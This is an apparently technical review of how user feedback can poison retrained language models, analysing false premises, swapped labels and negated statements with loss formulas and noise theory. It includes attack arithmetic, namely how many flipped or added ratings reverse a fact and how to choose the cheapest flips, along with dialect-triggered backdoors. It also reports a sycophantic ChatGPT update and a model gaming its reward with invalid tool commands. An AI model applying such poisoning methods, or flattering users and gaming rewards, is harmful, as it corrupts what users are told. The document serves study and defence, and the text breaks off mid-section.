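# Data poisoning through user feedback: how false premises, swapped labels and negated statements affect retrained models

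## How user feedback becomes training data, and three ways it goes wrong

Data poisoning means deliberately putting wrong or misleading examples into a machine-learning model's training data to change what the model learns. User feedback can introduce such examples because companies that run chatbots and coding assistants record what people type, how they rate the answers and what they do next, then retrain their models on a selection of those records. Some of the records are wrong. A person might give a false answer a thumbs-up because it sounded right, or because they want other people to get that answer too. The training procedure treats both ratings the same way. Researchers use "poisoning" only for the deliberate case and call wrong labels that arise from error, carelessness or disagreement "label noise".

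The models discussed here are mostly large language models, which write text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. They give every possible next token a probability, and retraining shifts those probabilities. The running example is the fact that Canberra is the capital of Australia. If enough of the new data ties "capital of Australia" to "Sydney", a model that used to answer correctly may stop doing so.

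### From a conversation to a training set

Suppose a user asks an assistant for Australia's capital and the model answers "Canberra". The service logs the conversation so far, the answer and the user's reaction. The fullest public account of what can happen next is Meta's *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026), which describes fifteen successive versions of the model behind the chat characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. Meta experimented with five signals: whether the user wrote back within ten minutes, a heart, a thumbs-up, a thumbs-down, and written feedback. *Learning New Skills after Deployment* (Xu, Ung and colleagues, 2023) describes a research chatbot whose users also gave specific reasons why an answer had failed. Coding assistants can rely on behaviour instead of ratings. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues) describes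 how the software company Cursor turns users' responses to a coding model into a training signal and ships a new version as often as every five hours. Cursor tracks whether the model's edits stay in the user's code and whether the user sends a dissatisfied follow-up.

A missing reaction can also become a label. Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, trained a model to predict which answers from Meta's assistant would receive a heart. Users gave one to about 0.1% of messages. The team built a set of a million examples, raised the share with hearts to 10%, and labelled the rest zero. A correct answer, such as "Canberra", would therefore count as a negative example if nobody reacted to it. Hearts also clustered in emotional conversations, recommendations and personal writing, and often came at the friendly end of a chat, so they are poor evidence of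 whether a factual answer was right.

The next step is filtering. At Meta, Nie and colleagues first removed material that failed privacy and safety checks. They then converted the prompts into vectors, grouped similar ones and discarded near-duplicates. Finally, they adjusted the proportions so that, for example, no single chat character supplied more than 3% of the conversations. Paid annotators then answered set questions about a reply, ranked alternatives by how engaging they were, or rewrote poor ones. None of these filters checks an answer against the facts, which is understandable in a product built for entertainment. A single thumbs-up for "Sydney" would probably get through, though discarding near-duplicates might remove some of the entries in a crude campaign that repeats one prompt many times.

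Filters can also have side effects. Jackson and colleagues at first discarded every example where their model had issued an invalid command to one of its tools. The model then learned to issue invalid commands on tasks it was likely to fail, because those examples never received a negative reward. The team had to restore them as negative examples. Han and colleagues tried a light safety filter, saw only marginal gains, and decided to keep adversarial examples in the training set, relying on a separate safety score to offset them. That score may hold back dangerous answers, but not factual errors that pose no safety risk, such as naming the wrong capital city.

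Systems vary a lot in how directly user feedback reaches the chat model. Nie and colleagues found user signals noisy even after extensive filtering, so they made annotators' preferences the main reward. They used only two user signals, continuing the chat and the thumbs-up, to help choose answers for further training. In such a system, a thumbs-up for "Sydney" first trains a classifier, and the classifier then influences which answers the chat model imitates. Most laboratory experiments train the chat model directly on the rating, which probably makes the model more vulnerable.

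### What each loss pushes up and down

Training lowers a number called the loss. Four losses cover most of the ways feedback enters a model. In the formulas, $x$ is the prompt with any earlier conversation, $y$ is an answer, $\pi_\theta(y|x)$ is the probability that the model being trained gives to that answer, and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is a frozen reference copy, usually the model from before this round of training. The function $\sigma$ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1.

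**Supervised fine-tuning (SFT)** trains the model to reproduce given answers. *How Far Can Camels Go?* (2023) gives the usual form:

$$L_{\text{SFT}} = -\sum_j m_j \log p_\theta(t_j \mid t_{<j}), \qquad m_j = \begin{cases}1 & \text{if token } t_j \text{ belongs to the answer}\\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

SFT raises the probability of every token in the stored answer, given everything before it. It lowers the probability of other tokens only because probabilities must add up to one, so it has no direct use for a thumbs-down. Developers can drop the example, or have someone rewrite the answer and train on the rewrite. They can also use a reward model to choose which answers to train on. In the rejection sampling that Nie and colleagues use, a model writes several answers to a logged prompt, a reward model scores them, and the best one is added to the SFT data if its score clears a threshold.

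**A reward model** predicts how good an answer is. From a pair in which people preferred $y_w$ to $y_l$, it learns by

$$L_R = -\log \sigma\big(r_\phi(x,y_w) - r_\phi(x,y_l)\big),$$

which pushes the winner's score up and the loser's down. Only the gap between them matters. For single clicks, developers train an ordinary yes-or-no classifier instead. The chat model then goes through reinforcement learning: it writes answers, and training makes the high-scoring ones likelier, with a penalty for drifting too far from the reference copy. Because the reward model also scores prompts that no user ever rated, its mistakes can travel beyond the conversations that caused them.

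**Direct preference optimization (DPO)** skips the separate reward model. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, showed that the chat model's own probabilities can stand in for the score:

$$L_{\text{DPO}} = -\log \sigma\left(\beta \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_w|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w|x)} - \beta \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_l|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l|x)}\right)$$

Here $\beta$ sets how closely the model must stay to the reference. Each step makes the preferred answer more likely relative to the rejected one, with a stronger push when the model currently ranks the pair the wrong way round. Because only the relative likelihood has to rise, both answers can become less likely. *Unintentional Unalignment* (2024) documents cases where the preferred answer becomes less likely while the loss falls steadily, which it calls likelihood displacement. *Understanding the Impact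 of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) describes a fall in both answers as common. Training on a pair of "Sydney" and "Canberra" could therefore move some probability to "Melbourne".

**KTO**, short for Kahneman-Tversky Optimization, does without pairs. It learns from single answers marked good or bad, which is the form thumbs data already has. In Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *KTO*, the loss is

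$$L_{\text{KTO}} = \lambda_y\Big[1 - \sigma\big(\pm\beta\,(r_\theta(x,y) - z_0)\big)\Big], \qquad r_\theta(x,y) = \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)},$$

with a plus sign for good answers and a minus sign for bad ones. The term $z_0$ estimates how far the model as a whole has moved from the reference, and $\lambda_y$ lets developers weight good and bad examples differently. KTO pushes approved answers up and disapproved answers down, each measured against that baseline.

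When a label strongly conflicts with what the model has learned from the rest of the data, DPO gives the example nearly full weight and KTO gives it almost none. Let $u$ be the number inside $\sigma$ in each loss, which is large when the model's output already fits the label and very negative when it conflicts with the label. Leaving constants aside, differentiating the losses gives each example a weight of $\sigma(-u)$ in DPO and $\sigma(u)(1-\sigma(u))$ in KTO. These weights are 0.5 and 0.25 at $u=0$, and about 0.98 and 0.02 at $u=-4$. Ethayarajh and colleagues consider this an advantage of KTO, since such examples may be mislabelled, but they concede that it can also keep the model from learning examples that are correct but hard.

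Both methods measure how far the model has moved from the reference copy, and in the usual set-up the model is identical to that copy when a round of training starts. So $u$ starts at zero for every example, whatever the model learned before. If it has already learned that the capital is Canberra, that does not make either loss discount a label in favour of Sydney.

### One fact, three corruptions

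The three corruptions differ in which part of the training record is wrong, and so in how they reach the loss.

| Corruption | Example | Where the error sits | Does the record supply another capital? |
|---|---|---|---|
| False premise | "Since Sydney is the capital, when was it chosen?", answered as if true | In the prompt, and in an answer that accepts it | Yes, if the answer repeats or relies on "Sydney" |
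| Label swap | Thumbs-up for "Sydney", thumbs-down for "Canberra" | In the rating | Yes, Sydney |
| Negation flip | "Canberra is not the capital" | In the truth value of a statement | No, unless only two answers are possible |

A **false premise** is a false claim that a question or correction takes for granted. People produce them without bad intent. *CREPE* (2022) found false presuppositions in 25% of the online forum questions it examined. In SFT, the question alone does little harm because its tokens have $m_j = 0$, so training never rewards the model for writing "Sydney is the capital" in the user's place. DPO and KTO likewise score the answer given the prompt. The damage comes from the reply. "Sydney became the capital in 1901" puts the falsehood into tokens that the loss makes more likely. A bare "In 1901" states nothing about Sydney but still trains the model to go along with the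 premise. If the reply is "The capital is Canberra, not Sydney", the same question helps train the model to correct the premise. When a user "corrects" the model with "Actually, it's Sydney", that message is also a user turn, so what the model learns depends on whether the stored reply accepts the claim.

Some training recipes break this rule. *Instruction Tuning With Loss Over Instructions* (2024) proposes scoring the prompt's tokens as well as the answer's, and *On the Effect of Instruction Tuning Loss on Generalization* (2025) proposes giving the two adjustable weights. Either scheme would train the model to produce the false premise directly, even when the reply rejects it.

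Models can often learn to spot questions with false premises. Hu, Luo and colleagues (2023), in *Won't Get Fooled Again*, wrote 2,365 such questions and found that language models already had the knowledge needed to rebut them. A few hundred training examples, 256 in one case, were enough to get the models to use it. Training on replies that accept false premises would presumably weaken that ability. Screening the data for false premises is difficult. Wang, Shwartz and Gonen (2026), in *Don't 'Well, Actually' Me Unless You Know What You're Talking About*, tested methods that extract a question's presuppositions and fact-check each one. Methods that did better on false premises tended to do worse on normal questions, because their weak fact-checkers also rejected true presuppositions.

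A **label swap** attaches the training signal to the wrong answer. It can be a wrong class, a reversed preference or a thumbs-up on a falsehood. In SFT, the model learns to imitate the approved answer, "Sydney". In a reward model or DPO, the two answers trade places in the loss formula, so training favours "Sydney" over "Canberra". At the first step of DPO, the gradient from a swapped pair is equal in size and opposite in direction to the gradient from a correct copy of the same pair. KTO receives two separate errors, one rewarding "Sydney" and one penalizing "Canberra". Whichever loss the developer uses, a swapped record trains the model towards a specific wrong answer. How many swaps it takes to change the model's final answer is a theoretical question.

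A **negation flip** reverses the truth of a statement by adding or removing "not". Using "Canberra is not the capital" as an SFT target makes the model more likely to produce that sentence, but doesn't specify which city is the capital. Machine learning has a similar concept called the complementary label, which specifies a class that an item does *not* belong to. Ishida, Niu and colleagues (2017) point out in *Learning from Complementary Labels* that with two classes, such a label is as informative as an ordinary one, since "not class 1" can only mean class 2. With more classes, it is less informative. They trained simple classifiers on handwritten digits using only labels such as "not a 7", and accuracy fell from about 95% with three digits to between 56% and 59% with all ten.

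Their labels were true and a negation flip is false, but the same logic applies. For "Is Canberra the capital, yes or no?", changing the answer to "no" is a label swap. For "What is the capital?", the flip rejects Canberra without favoring Sydney, Melbourne or any other city, so the model's existing associations probably determine which city becomes more likely. A thumbs-down on "Canberra" with no thumbs-up for another answer likewise leaves the replacement unspecified. Adding "not" can also make a false statement true ("Sydney is not the capital"), so the word alone is not a sign of corruption.

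These three categories are not a standard taxonomy. *Can Small-Scale Data Poisoning Exacerbate Dialect-Linked Biases in Large Language Models?* (Abbas, Awad and Tajeddine, 2025) sorts poisoning into five overlapping groups: label flipping, triggers, false or slanted content, removal of useful data, and manipulation of style. Label swaps closely match label flipping, while false premises and negation flips would both fall into the same group, false or slanted content.

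### Error, intent and the kind of damage

A wrong label has the same effect on each of the four losses whether it is a mistake or an attack. Intent still matters because it changes the pattern of the errors. Honest mistakes about Australia's capital may cluster on Sydney, the largest city, but across a whole dataset such mistakes point in many directions, while a poisoner can make every example point the same way. Innocent feedback can also be biased in one direction. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that an April 2025 update to ChatGPT used thumbs-up and thumbs-down data as an extra reward, which the company believes helped make the model too eager to please.

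Attackers differ in how much of the training data they control. Someone who can edit the training set can write the question, the answer and the rating. In the threat model of *LLM Hypnosis* (Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues, 2025), an ordinary user chooses only the prompt and the rating, and the model generates the answer. This attacker must therefore get the model to give a false answer, such as "Sydney", before upvoting it.

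The damage can be general, targeted or conditional. General damage makes the model worse at many things, such as judging questions across a whole subject. Targeted damage changes the answer about Australia's capital and leaves the rest alone. With conditional damage, called a backdoor, the model says "Sydney" only when a chosen trigger is in the input and answers correctly otherwise. A dialect can be a trigger, not just an unusual keyword. Abbas and colleagues paired prompts written in African American Vernacular English with toxic answers. Toxicity then rose on inputs in that dialect but was comparatively unaffected on the same content in Standard American English, so testing only in the standard dialect would have missed most of the problem.

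### The basic measures

Clean accuracy is a model's performance on ordinary test items that nobody has tampered with. It detects general damage well but targeted damage badly, since one wrong answer about a capital city barely changes an average over thousands of questions. The attack success rate measures targeted damage as the share of test items on which the model gives the answer the poisoner wanted. Hillel and colleagues measure it in two ways, first by having the model choose between a healthy and a poisoned statement, and then by asking open questions and having another language model judge the answers. They track general ability on a separate test. The two success rates are not interchangeable, because a model can pick a false statement from a list and still not volunteer it in response to an open question.

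The belief margin looks beneath the final answer. It is the log-probability of the true answer minus that of a false rival:

$$M = \log p(\text{Canberra} \mid x) - \log p(\text{Sydney} \mid x)$$

If a model gives Canberra a probability of 0.90 and Sydney 0.05, the margin is about 2.9. If poisoning changes those probabilities to 0.30 and 0.60, the margin falls to about −0.7, and a negative margin means the false answer is more probable. The margin can reveal a shift long before the model's answer changes, but it covers only two candidates. With Canberra at 0.09 and Sydney at 0.01, the margin is still 2.2, yet the model will nearly always give another answer. This can happen after a negation flip or likelihood displacement.

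Researchers describe the amount of poisoned data either by the poison ratio, which is the share of training examples that are poisoned, or by the absolute number of poisoned examples. Two hundred poisoned examples make up 10% of a set of 2,000 but 1% of a set of 20,000. If the damage depends on the ratio, a large volume of honest feedback protects a popular service, but that volume helps much less if the damage depends on the absolute number.

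### The missing comparison

Ranking the three corruptions would require training the same model on the same facts, by the same method, with equal numbers of false premises, label swaps and negation flips. No published study appears to have done this. *Analyzing the Effect of Noise in LLM Fine-tuning* (2026) has a similar design. It fine-tuned three models with 20%, 30% or 40% of the examples corrupted, and compared wrong labels with typing errors and bad grammar in the input. On one sentiment task, the small model Qwen2 scored 94.4% after clean training, 57.7% with 40% of labels flipped, and 94.2% with typing errors in 40% of inputs. That fits the idea that errors in the target do more harm than errors in the prompt. But typing errors do not make a prompt false, and the study did not test false premises or negation. *Sensitivity of Small Language Models to Fine-tuning Data Contamination*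 (2025) compared four kinds of corruption at four matched levels, but these also differ from the three discussed here. They include reversed words and answers that do the opposite of what the instruction asked.

*In RAG We Trust?* (2026) uses both swaps and negations. It replaces Paris with Madrid in one passage and inserts "never" into a statement about Barack Obama's presidency in another. The model reads the altered passages while answering, but its parameters don't change, so the results don't measure the effects of retraining. The study does show a practical obstacle to comparing types of corruption fairly. An editing rule can only corrupt a passage that contains something it can change, so there can be fewer corruptions than requested, and the study reports both numbers. Feedback data would raise the same difficulty, because a swap needs a plausible rival answer, a negation needs a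 statement to reverse, and a false premise needs a reply that accepts it.

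## What theory predicts about wrong labels

The number of wrong labels a model can tolerate depends mainly on whether the errors are random or chosen by someone. If they are random, a learner with enough data can find the right rule even when nearly half its labels are wrong. An adversary who controls one example in eleven can keep any ordinary learner from reliably reaching 90% accuracy, however much data the learner collects. Both results are more than thirty years old and concern yes-or-no rules rather than language models, but much of the later theory of noisy feedback builds on them.

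### Random errors and chosen errors

In *Learning From Noisy Examples*, Angluin and Laird (1988) describe a customs official who wants a rule for spotting smugglers. The official searches a number of travellers, and each search independently has the same chance $\eta$ of giving the wrong verdict, for instance because the official misses a stash. The official then takes a finite list of candidate rules and picks the one that disagrees with the fewest verdicts.

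Take a rule that misjudges a share $d$ of travellers. It disagrees with a verdict when the rule is wrong and the verdict right, or the other way round, so its rate of disagreement is

$$d(1-\eta) + (1-d)\eta = \eta + d(1-2\eta).$$

The correct rule has $d=0$ and disagrees at rate $\eta$. A rule with an error above $\varepsilon$ disagrees more often, by at least $\varepsilon(1-2\eta)$. While $\eta$ is below one half this gap is positive, and enough examples will reveal it. At one half the verdicts are coin tosses. With $N$ candidate rules and an acceptable failure probability $\delta$, it is sufficient to have

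$$m \ge \frac{2}{\varepsilon^2(1-2\eta)^2}\,\ln\frac{2N}{\delta}$$

examples, where $\eta$ can be any known upper bound on the noise rate. Noise therefore multiplies the data requirement by $1/(1-2\eta)^2$, which is about 2.8 at 20% noise, 25 at 40% and 100 at 45%. The official need not know the noise rate in advance, because the best rule's rate of disagreement is an estimate of it.

Kearns (1998), in *Efficient Noise-Tolerant Learning From Statistical Queries*, credits Angluin and Laird with the first formal treatment of random label noise and notes that it also became a common set-up for experiments. Such experiments provide little evidence about deliberate poisoning.

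Kearns and Li (1993), in *Learning in the Presence of Malicious Errors*, let an adversary replace a share $\eta$ of the examples, both content and label, with anything it likes. They prove that no learner can guarantee an error below $\varepsilon$ unless $\eta < \varepsilon/(1+\varepsilon)$. Guaranteeing 90% accuracy therefore requires that less than about 9% of the data be malicious.

An example shows why more data doesn't help. Suppose a learner must classify statements as true or false with an error below 10%. It receives 110 statements labelled true, made up of 90 that nobody disputes, 10 copies of "Canberra is the capital" and 10 of "Sydney is the capital". It also receives 110 labelled false, made up of another 90 undisputed statements and 10 copies of each of the same two claims. An adversary may have forged the entries that favour Sydney or those that favour Canberra. The data are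 identical in both cases, so no algorithm can determine which entries are forged. A wrong guess misclassifies 10 of every 100 genuine statements, so it misses the target, even though only 10 in every 110 entries are forged, which is exactly $0.1/1.1$.

A learner that is allowed to answer at random can do somewhat better. *Randomized Hypotheses and Minimum Disagreement Hypothesis for Learning with Noise* describes a strategy that tolerates malicious error rates just below $2\varepsilon/(1+2\varepsilon)$, or about 17% for the same target. In the example, deciding the disputed statements by coin toss would give an error of 5%.

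Feedback data falls between these two models, since users choose the prompts and the ratings but not the answers.

### Which answers get confused

Theorists describe the pattern of label errors with a noise transition matrix. Each row stands for a true label and lists the probabilities of the labels that raters report, so each row adds up to one. For two labels it is

$$T=\begin{pmatrix}1-\varepsilon_p & \varepsilon_p\\ \varepsilon_n & 1-\varepsilon_n\end{pmatrix}.$$

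Label noise is symmetric if the two error rates are equal and class-dependent if they differ. It is input-dependent if the rates change from one question to the next.

With more than two possible answers, the effect of errors depends heavily on which wrong answers they favour. Suppose raters choose Australia's capital from four cities and are wrong 60% of the time. If their errors are spread evenly, Canberra still leads with 40%, against 20% for each of the others. If every wrong rater picks Sydney, Sydney wins by 60% to 40%. In general, with $k$ possible answers, evenly spread errors leave the right answer ahead as long as the error rate $\eta$ is below $(k-1)/k$. If all the errors favour one wrong answer, $\eta$ must be below one half. By the same arithmetic, a negation flip should promote any one false answer less than a label swap does, though none of these theorems covers negated statements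 directly.

For preference pairs, class-dependent noise is equivalent to symmetric noise, because which answer comes first is arbitrary and swapping the positions swaps the label. *ROPO* (Liang, Chen and colleagues, 2024) makes this observation, and *On Symmetric Losses for Robust Policy Optimization with Noisy Preferences* (Nishimori, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) proves it and gives the equivalent symmetric rate. If the first answer is better in 80% of pairs, and raters label all of those correctly but mislabel half of the others, that rate is 10%.

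This equivalence concerns the loss averaged over the whole dataset, and an average can hide errors that always affect the same pairs. Nishimori and colleagues give the example of a rater who prefers GPT-4's answers to an older model's regardless of quality. That rater is wrong every time the older model did better, whereas their lemma assumes that both error rates are below one half. Reshuffling the positions would not correct any of those judgments.

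When the rate of labelling errors varies with the input, a learner can choose the wrong rule even if most labels are right. Angluin and Laird give an example that can be adapted to two yes-or-no questions, both with the true answer "yes". Question *a* makes up 10% of the data, and raters get it wrong 60% of the time. Question *b* makes up the other 90%, and they get it wrong 48% of the time. The correct rule, "yes" to both, disagrees with 49.2% of the labels, but "no" to *a* and "yes" to *b* disagrees with only 47.2%. A learner that minimises disagreements will therefore learn the wrong answer to *a*, and more data makes this outcome more certain. A popular misconception, such as the belief that Sydney is Australia's capital, could have the same effect without any attacker.

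None of this covers errors in the prompt, where a false premise would appear. Angluin and Laird warn that if noise alters the example itself, the learner is studying a different population from the one it will later encounter. They also cite a 1986 experiment by Quinlan on classification rules, in which wrong labels generally mattered more than errors in the input. The malicious model does allow a forged prompt with a reply that accepts it, but it doesn't separate the effect of the prompt from that of the reply.

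### What random flips do to a preference

Let $p$ be the probability that an honest rater prefers "Canberra" to "Sydney", and let each rating flip with probability $\eta$. A recorded preference for Canberra is either an honest one that survived or an opposite one that flipped:

$$\tilde p = (1-\eta)p + \eta(1-p) = \eta + (1-2\eta)p.$$

Subtracting one half from both sides gives $\tilde p - \tfrac12 = (1-2\eta)(p-\tfrac12)$. Random flips shrink the majority towards a tie but cannot reverse it when $\eta$ is below one half. Liang and colleagues prove that the preference DPO learns at its optimum follows the same formula.

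What happens to the model's answer depends on the training method. SFT on the approved answers, if it reaches its minimum, reproduces the shares in the data. With only two answers in play, the belief margin then equals the log-odds, $\log(\tilde p/(1-\tilde p))$. At the minimum of the DPO loss, the number inside $\sigma$ equals the same log-odds, and rearranging gives

$$M = M_{\text{ref}} + \frac{1}{\beta}\log\frac{\tilde p}{1-\tilde p},$$

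where $M_{\text{ref}}$ is the margin of the reference copy. The data in this case adds to what the model already believed instead of replacing it. The table uses $p=0.9$ and $\beta=0.1$, a common setting.

| Flip rate | Recorded preference for Canberra | Log-odds (the belief margin after SFT) | Change in belief margin after DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.90 | 2.20 | +22.0 |
| 0.2 | 0.74 | 1.05 | +10.5 |
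| 0.4 | 0.58 | 0.32 | +3.2 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0 | 0 |

A flip rate of 0.2 is realistic and 0.4 is probably pessimistic. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) puts most real annotation noise between 5% and 20%, but Liang and colleagues cite studies that found 20% to 40%. Part of the difference may come from whether ambiguous comparisons count as noise.

Nishimori and colleagues prove that if a reward model ranks every pair of answers correctly, the chat model trained on it will score higher on the true reward than the reference copy did, even if the size of each reward is wrong. Wrong labels do increase the amount of data needed, however. *Provably Robust DPO* (Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan, 2024) analyses a version of DPO that corrects for a known flip rate $\eta$. It bounds the error by a multiple of $\frac{1}{1-2\eta}\sqrt{d/n}$, with $d$ parameters and $n$ pairs. Matching the bound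 for unflipped labels therefore takes $1/(1-2\eta)^2$ times as many pairs, the same factor as in Angluin and Laird's theorem.

### One question among 10,000 ratings

The same number of wrong ratings does far more harm when they all concern one question than when they are spread across many. Suppose a company collects 10,000 ratings, of which 100 compare "Canberra" with "Sydney", and 90 of those are right and 10 are wrong.

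If 5% of all 10,000 ratings flip at random, 500 change, but only about five of those are among the 100 ratings about Australia's capital. The expected number of right ratings about the capital is then $90 \times 0.95 + 10 \times 0.05 = 86$. An attacker who flips 50 of the 90 right ratings changes just 0.5% of the dataset and leaves 40 right and 60 wrong. Even 41 flips would reverse the majority, leaving 49 right and 51 wrong. An audit of a random sample of ratings would find ten times as many errors from the harmless random flips as from the attack.

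Flipping a majority of the labels reverses the model's answer under SFT, at least in theory, because the model learns to give each answer as often as it appears in the training data. Under DPO it may not, because the attacker must also overcome the model's original preference. Suppose the reference copy starts with the belief margin of 2.9 from the earlier example. After 41 flips, the data subtracts only 0.4 from that margin, so the model still prefers Canberra. The margin turns negative at 48 flips.

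An ordinary user can add ratings but cannot edit other people's. If 90 ratings are right and ten are wrong, users must add 81 false ratings to outnumber the right ones, about 0.8% of the enlarged dataset. Under DPO, with the same reference copy, they would have to add 111. Adding takes more ratings than flipping because each flip removes a right rating as well as adding a wrong one.

*Policy Teaching via Data Poisoning in Learning from Human Preferences* (Nika, Nöther and colleagues, 2025) studies attackers who can only add preference pairs. These attackers are stronger than any user, since they know everything about the training set-up and can write pairs with whatever difference in features they need. Even so, the work gives some reason to doubt that large datasets are easy targets, because the number of pairs an attacker must add grows linearly with the size of the original dataset, according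 to the summary in *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF* (Yang, Xu and Lai, 2026). Nika and colleagues also find that the further the attacker's goal is from the reference copy, the more DPO tends to stay near that copy compared with training through a reward model.

In the capital-city example, though, only the honest ratings on that question count. If the service grows tenfold and the question receives 900 right ratings and 100 wrong ones, an attacker must add 801 wrong ratings. If all the growth is in other subjects, 81 are still enough. Facts that few people ask about would be the easiest to change, even on a very popular service.

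### The cheapest set of flips

The flips discussed so far all concerned the question the attacker wants to change. Kusaka, Saito and colleagues (2025), in *Cost-Minimized Label-Flipping Poisoning Attack to LLM Alignment*, show that an attacker can sometimes do better by flipping the labels on other comparisons. Their attacker is an annotator who knows the whole dataset and can change any preference label, but not the prompts or answers. The attacker wants to steer a reward model to a chosen target with as few flips as possible.

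The reward model converts each prompt and answer into $n$ features, which are numbers from inside a language model. The score is a weighted sum of these features. In the main analysis, training sets only the weights. For comparison $i$, let $v_i$ be the features of the first answer minus those of the second, and $\theta_i$ the probability that the label favours the first. At the training optimum, the labels affect the weights only through the sum $\sum_i \theta_i v_i$, which has $n$ entries however many comparisons there are. Two sets of flipped labels that change this sum by the same amount therefore produce the same reward model.

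Suppose there is a single feature, and three comparisons have differences of 1, 1 and 2. Flipping the first two lowers the sum by 2, and flipping only the third lowers it by the same amount with half as many flips. The third comparison might be about a different subject, as long as the reward model represents it with the same feature.

Now let $\theta_O$ hold the original label probabilities, $\theta_A$ those of some attack that already works, and $\Phi$ the vectors $v_i$ as its columns. The cheapest equivalent change $\zeta$ solves

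$$\min_{\zeta}\ \lVert\zeta\rVert \quad \text{subject to} \quad \Phi\zeta = \Phi(\theta_A-\theta_O), \qquad -\theta_O \le \zeta \le 1-\theta_O.$$

The equation guarantees the same reward model, and the inequalities keep every probability between 0 and 1. The problem is convex, so any local minimum is also global and standard software can find it. If the quantity being minimised is the total amount of flipping, the problem becomes a linear programme.

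Kusaka and colleagues also prove a lower bound on the number of flips an equivalent attack needs. Some of the original attack's flips cancel out or have no effect on the features. Projecting them away leaves a vector $q$, and any equivalent attack needs at least $\lVert q\rVert_2^2/\lVert q\rVert_\infty$ flips, where the denominator is the largest absolute entry of $q$. Adding features never reduces the number of flips needed, because the flips must then satisfy more conditions. On synthetic data, equivalent attacks needed fewer flips than the original once there were about five times as many comparisons as features.

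The savings were smaller on real data. The team started from an existing attack that flips 5% of the labels to make a model write longer answers, then trained three language models with DPO. Their method needed 8% to 13% fewer flips on PKU-SafeRLHF, a dataset of about 74,000 comparisons. On HH-RLHF, which has about 161,000, it needed 20% to 30% fewer, or at best about 5,600 flips instead of 8,000. It saved no flips on a dataset of 3,820 comparisons, which is fewer than 1.25 per feature even in the smallest model.

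The attack with fewer flips was also weaker in several cases. On HH-RLHF, the original attack made Phi-3.5-mini's answers 55% longer, and the version with fewer flips made them 27% longer. The two Llama-2 models kept more of the effect. Kusaka and colleagues report no run that dropped the same number of flips at random, so it is hard to know how much the optimisation contributed. Longer answers are also a general change of style, and they did not test whether flips on other subjects could teach a model one specific falsehood.

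The theorem idealises the setting of these experiments in several ways. It lets the attacker adjust label probabilities continuously, but a real label is either flipped or not, so the solution needs rounding. It also assumes that the victim's training finds the exact optimum. The guarantee weakens when training changes the features as well as the weights, as full DPO does, because the attacker's target is then one possible outcome of training rather than the only one.

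Yang and colleagues assume that each label is either flipped or left unchanged. They study DPO in a log-linear model, where each answer's probability is proportional to the exponential of a weighted sum of features. Flipping pair $i$ shifts the gradient by a fixed vector of length $\beta\lVert v_i\rVert$, whatever the current parameters, and the attacker needs a set of flips whose shifts add up to a required total. Deciding whether such a set exists is NP-hard in general, so no known algorithm solves every large case efficiently. Any exact attack also needs at least $\lVert g\rVert/(2\beta)$ flips, where $g$ is the gradient of the clean loss at the attacker's target. This minimum is higher when the clean data push the parameters more strongly away from the target.

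*Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks* (2026), a follow-up by the same researchers, uses this length to score how much harm a flip could do. A developer can compute the score before training. Pairs with very different answers score highest. Two replies that differ only in the name of a city may have similar features, so a wrong label on that pair would have little effect. An attacker might then do more harm by flipping labels on pairs of longer replies that differ in more ways.

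### Where the assumptions fail

Errors in real feedback are often not independent. If a hundred users read the same mistaken web page, their feedback is not a hundred separate pieces of evidence, but it counts as a hundred in the sample-size formulas. Shared tastes cause a similar problem. OpenAI's account of its sycophantic ChatGPT update describes a signal that was biased in one direction. A larger sample of such ratings would have measured the bias more precisely without removing it.

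The theory also assumes that the model fits the majority label. Angluin and Laird prove that finding the rule with the fewest disagreements is NP-complete even for very simple logical rules, and nothing guarantees that training a neural network will find it. Developers usually stop well short of the optimum, after a few passes through the data, so the changes in the table are probably larger than those in most real training runs. Training for longer is risky because many prompts in feedback data receive only one rating, which leaves no majority to fit. If that rating is wrong, the DPO loss on the pair keeps falling as the model moves further towards the wrong answer. Early stopping and the influence of other examples limit this movement. The experiments that vary the share of wrong labels measure the net effect in practice.

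That influence contradicts the remaining assumption, that each question is independent of the others. A language model uses the same parameters for "What is the capital of Australia?" and "Where does Australia's parliament sit?", so honest ratings on the second question may protect the answer to the first. An attacker who needs 81 false ratings in the simple count might need many more. But false ratings on other questions can also change the answer, as the analysis by Kusaka and colleagues shows for reward models, so a developer who inspects only the ratings about Canberra could miss the flips responsible.

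## Experiments that vary the share of wrong labels and answers

Neural networks usually still learn well when 10% or 20% of their training labels are wrong at random, and some do so with far more. They do worse when the labels are wrong in a consistent way, as theory predicts. Training a language model on wrong answers about one subject can also make it dishonest or harmful when it answers questions about others, a risk that the theory of labels does not cover. In one set of experiments, making 1% of the answers wrong was enough to cause a measurable change.

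### Memorising noise and learning through it

A neural network can memorise random labels. In *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016) gave every image in two standard collections a random label. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, one network matched all of its random training labels but scored 9.8% on new images, about the same as guessing. Trained on the true labels, it scored between 86% and 89%. On ImageNet, which has about a million images in 1,000 classes, a network matched 95% of the random labels. When Zhang and colleagues randomised only some of the CIFAR-10 labels, the networks still memorised every training label, and accuracy on new images fell steadily as the random share grew. *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026) still treats it as a puzzle why fitting every example does little harm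 when the labels are true.

A network can memorise wrong labels and still learn the right pattern. Rolnick, Veit and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Learning is Robust to Massive Label Noise*, kept a fixed set of correct labels and added random ones. On MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, a network trained with 100 random labels for every correct one still identified 91% of new digits correctly. Random labels are sometimes right by chance, so about 11 of every 101 labels were correct, compared with about 10 for each wrong digit, and this small difference was enough for the network to learn from. On CIFAR-10, the best network scored 85% with ten random labels for every correct one.

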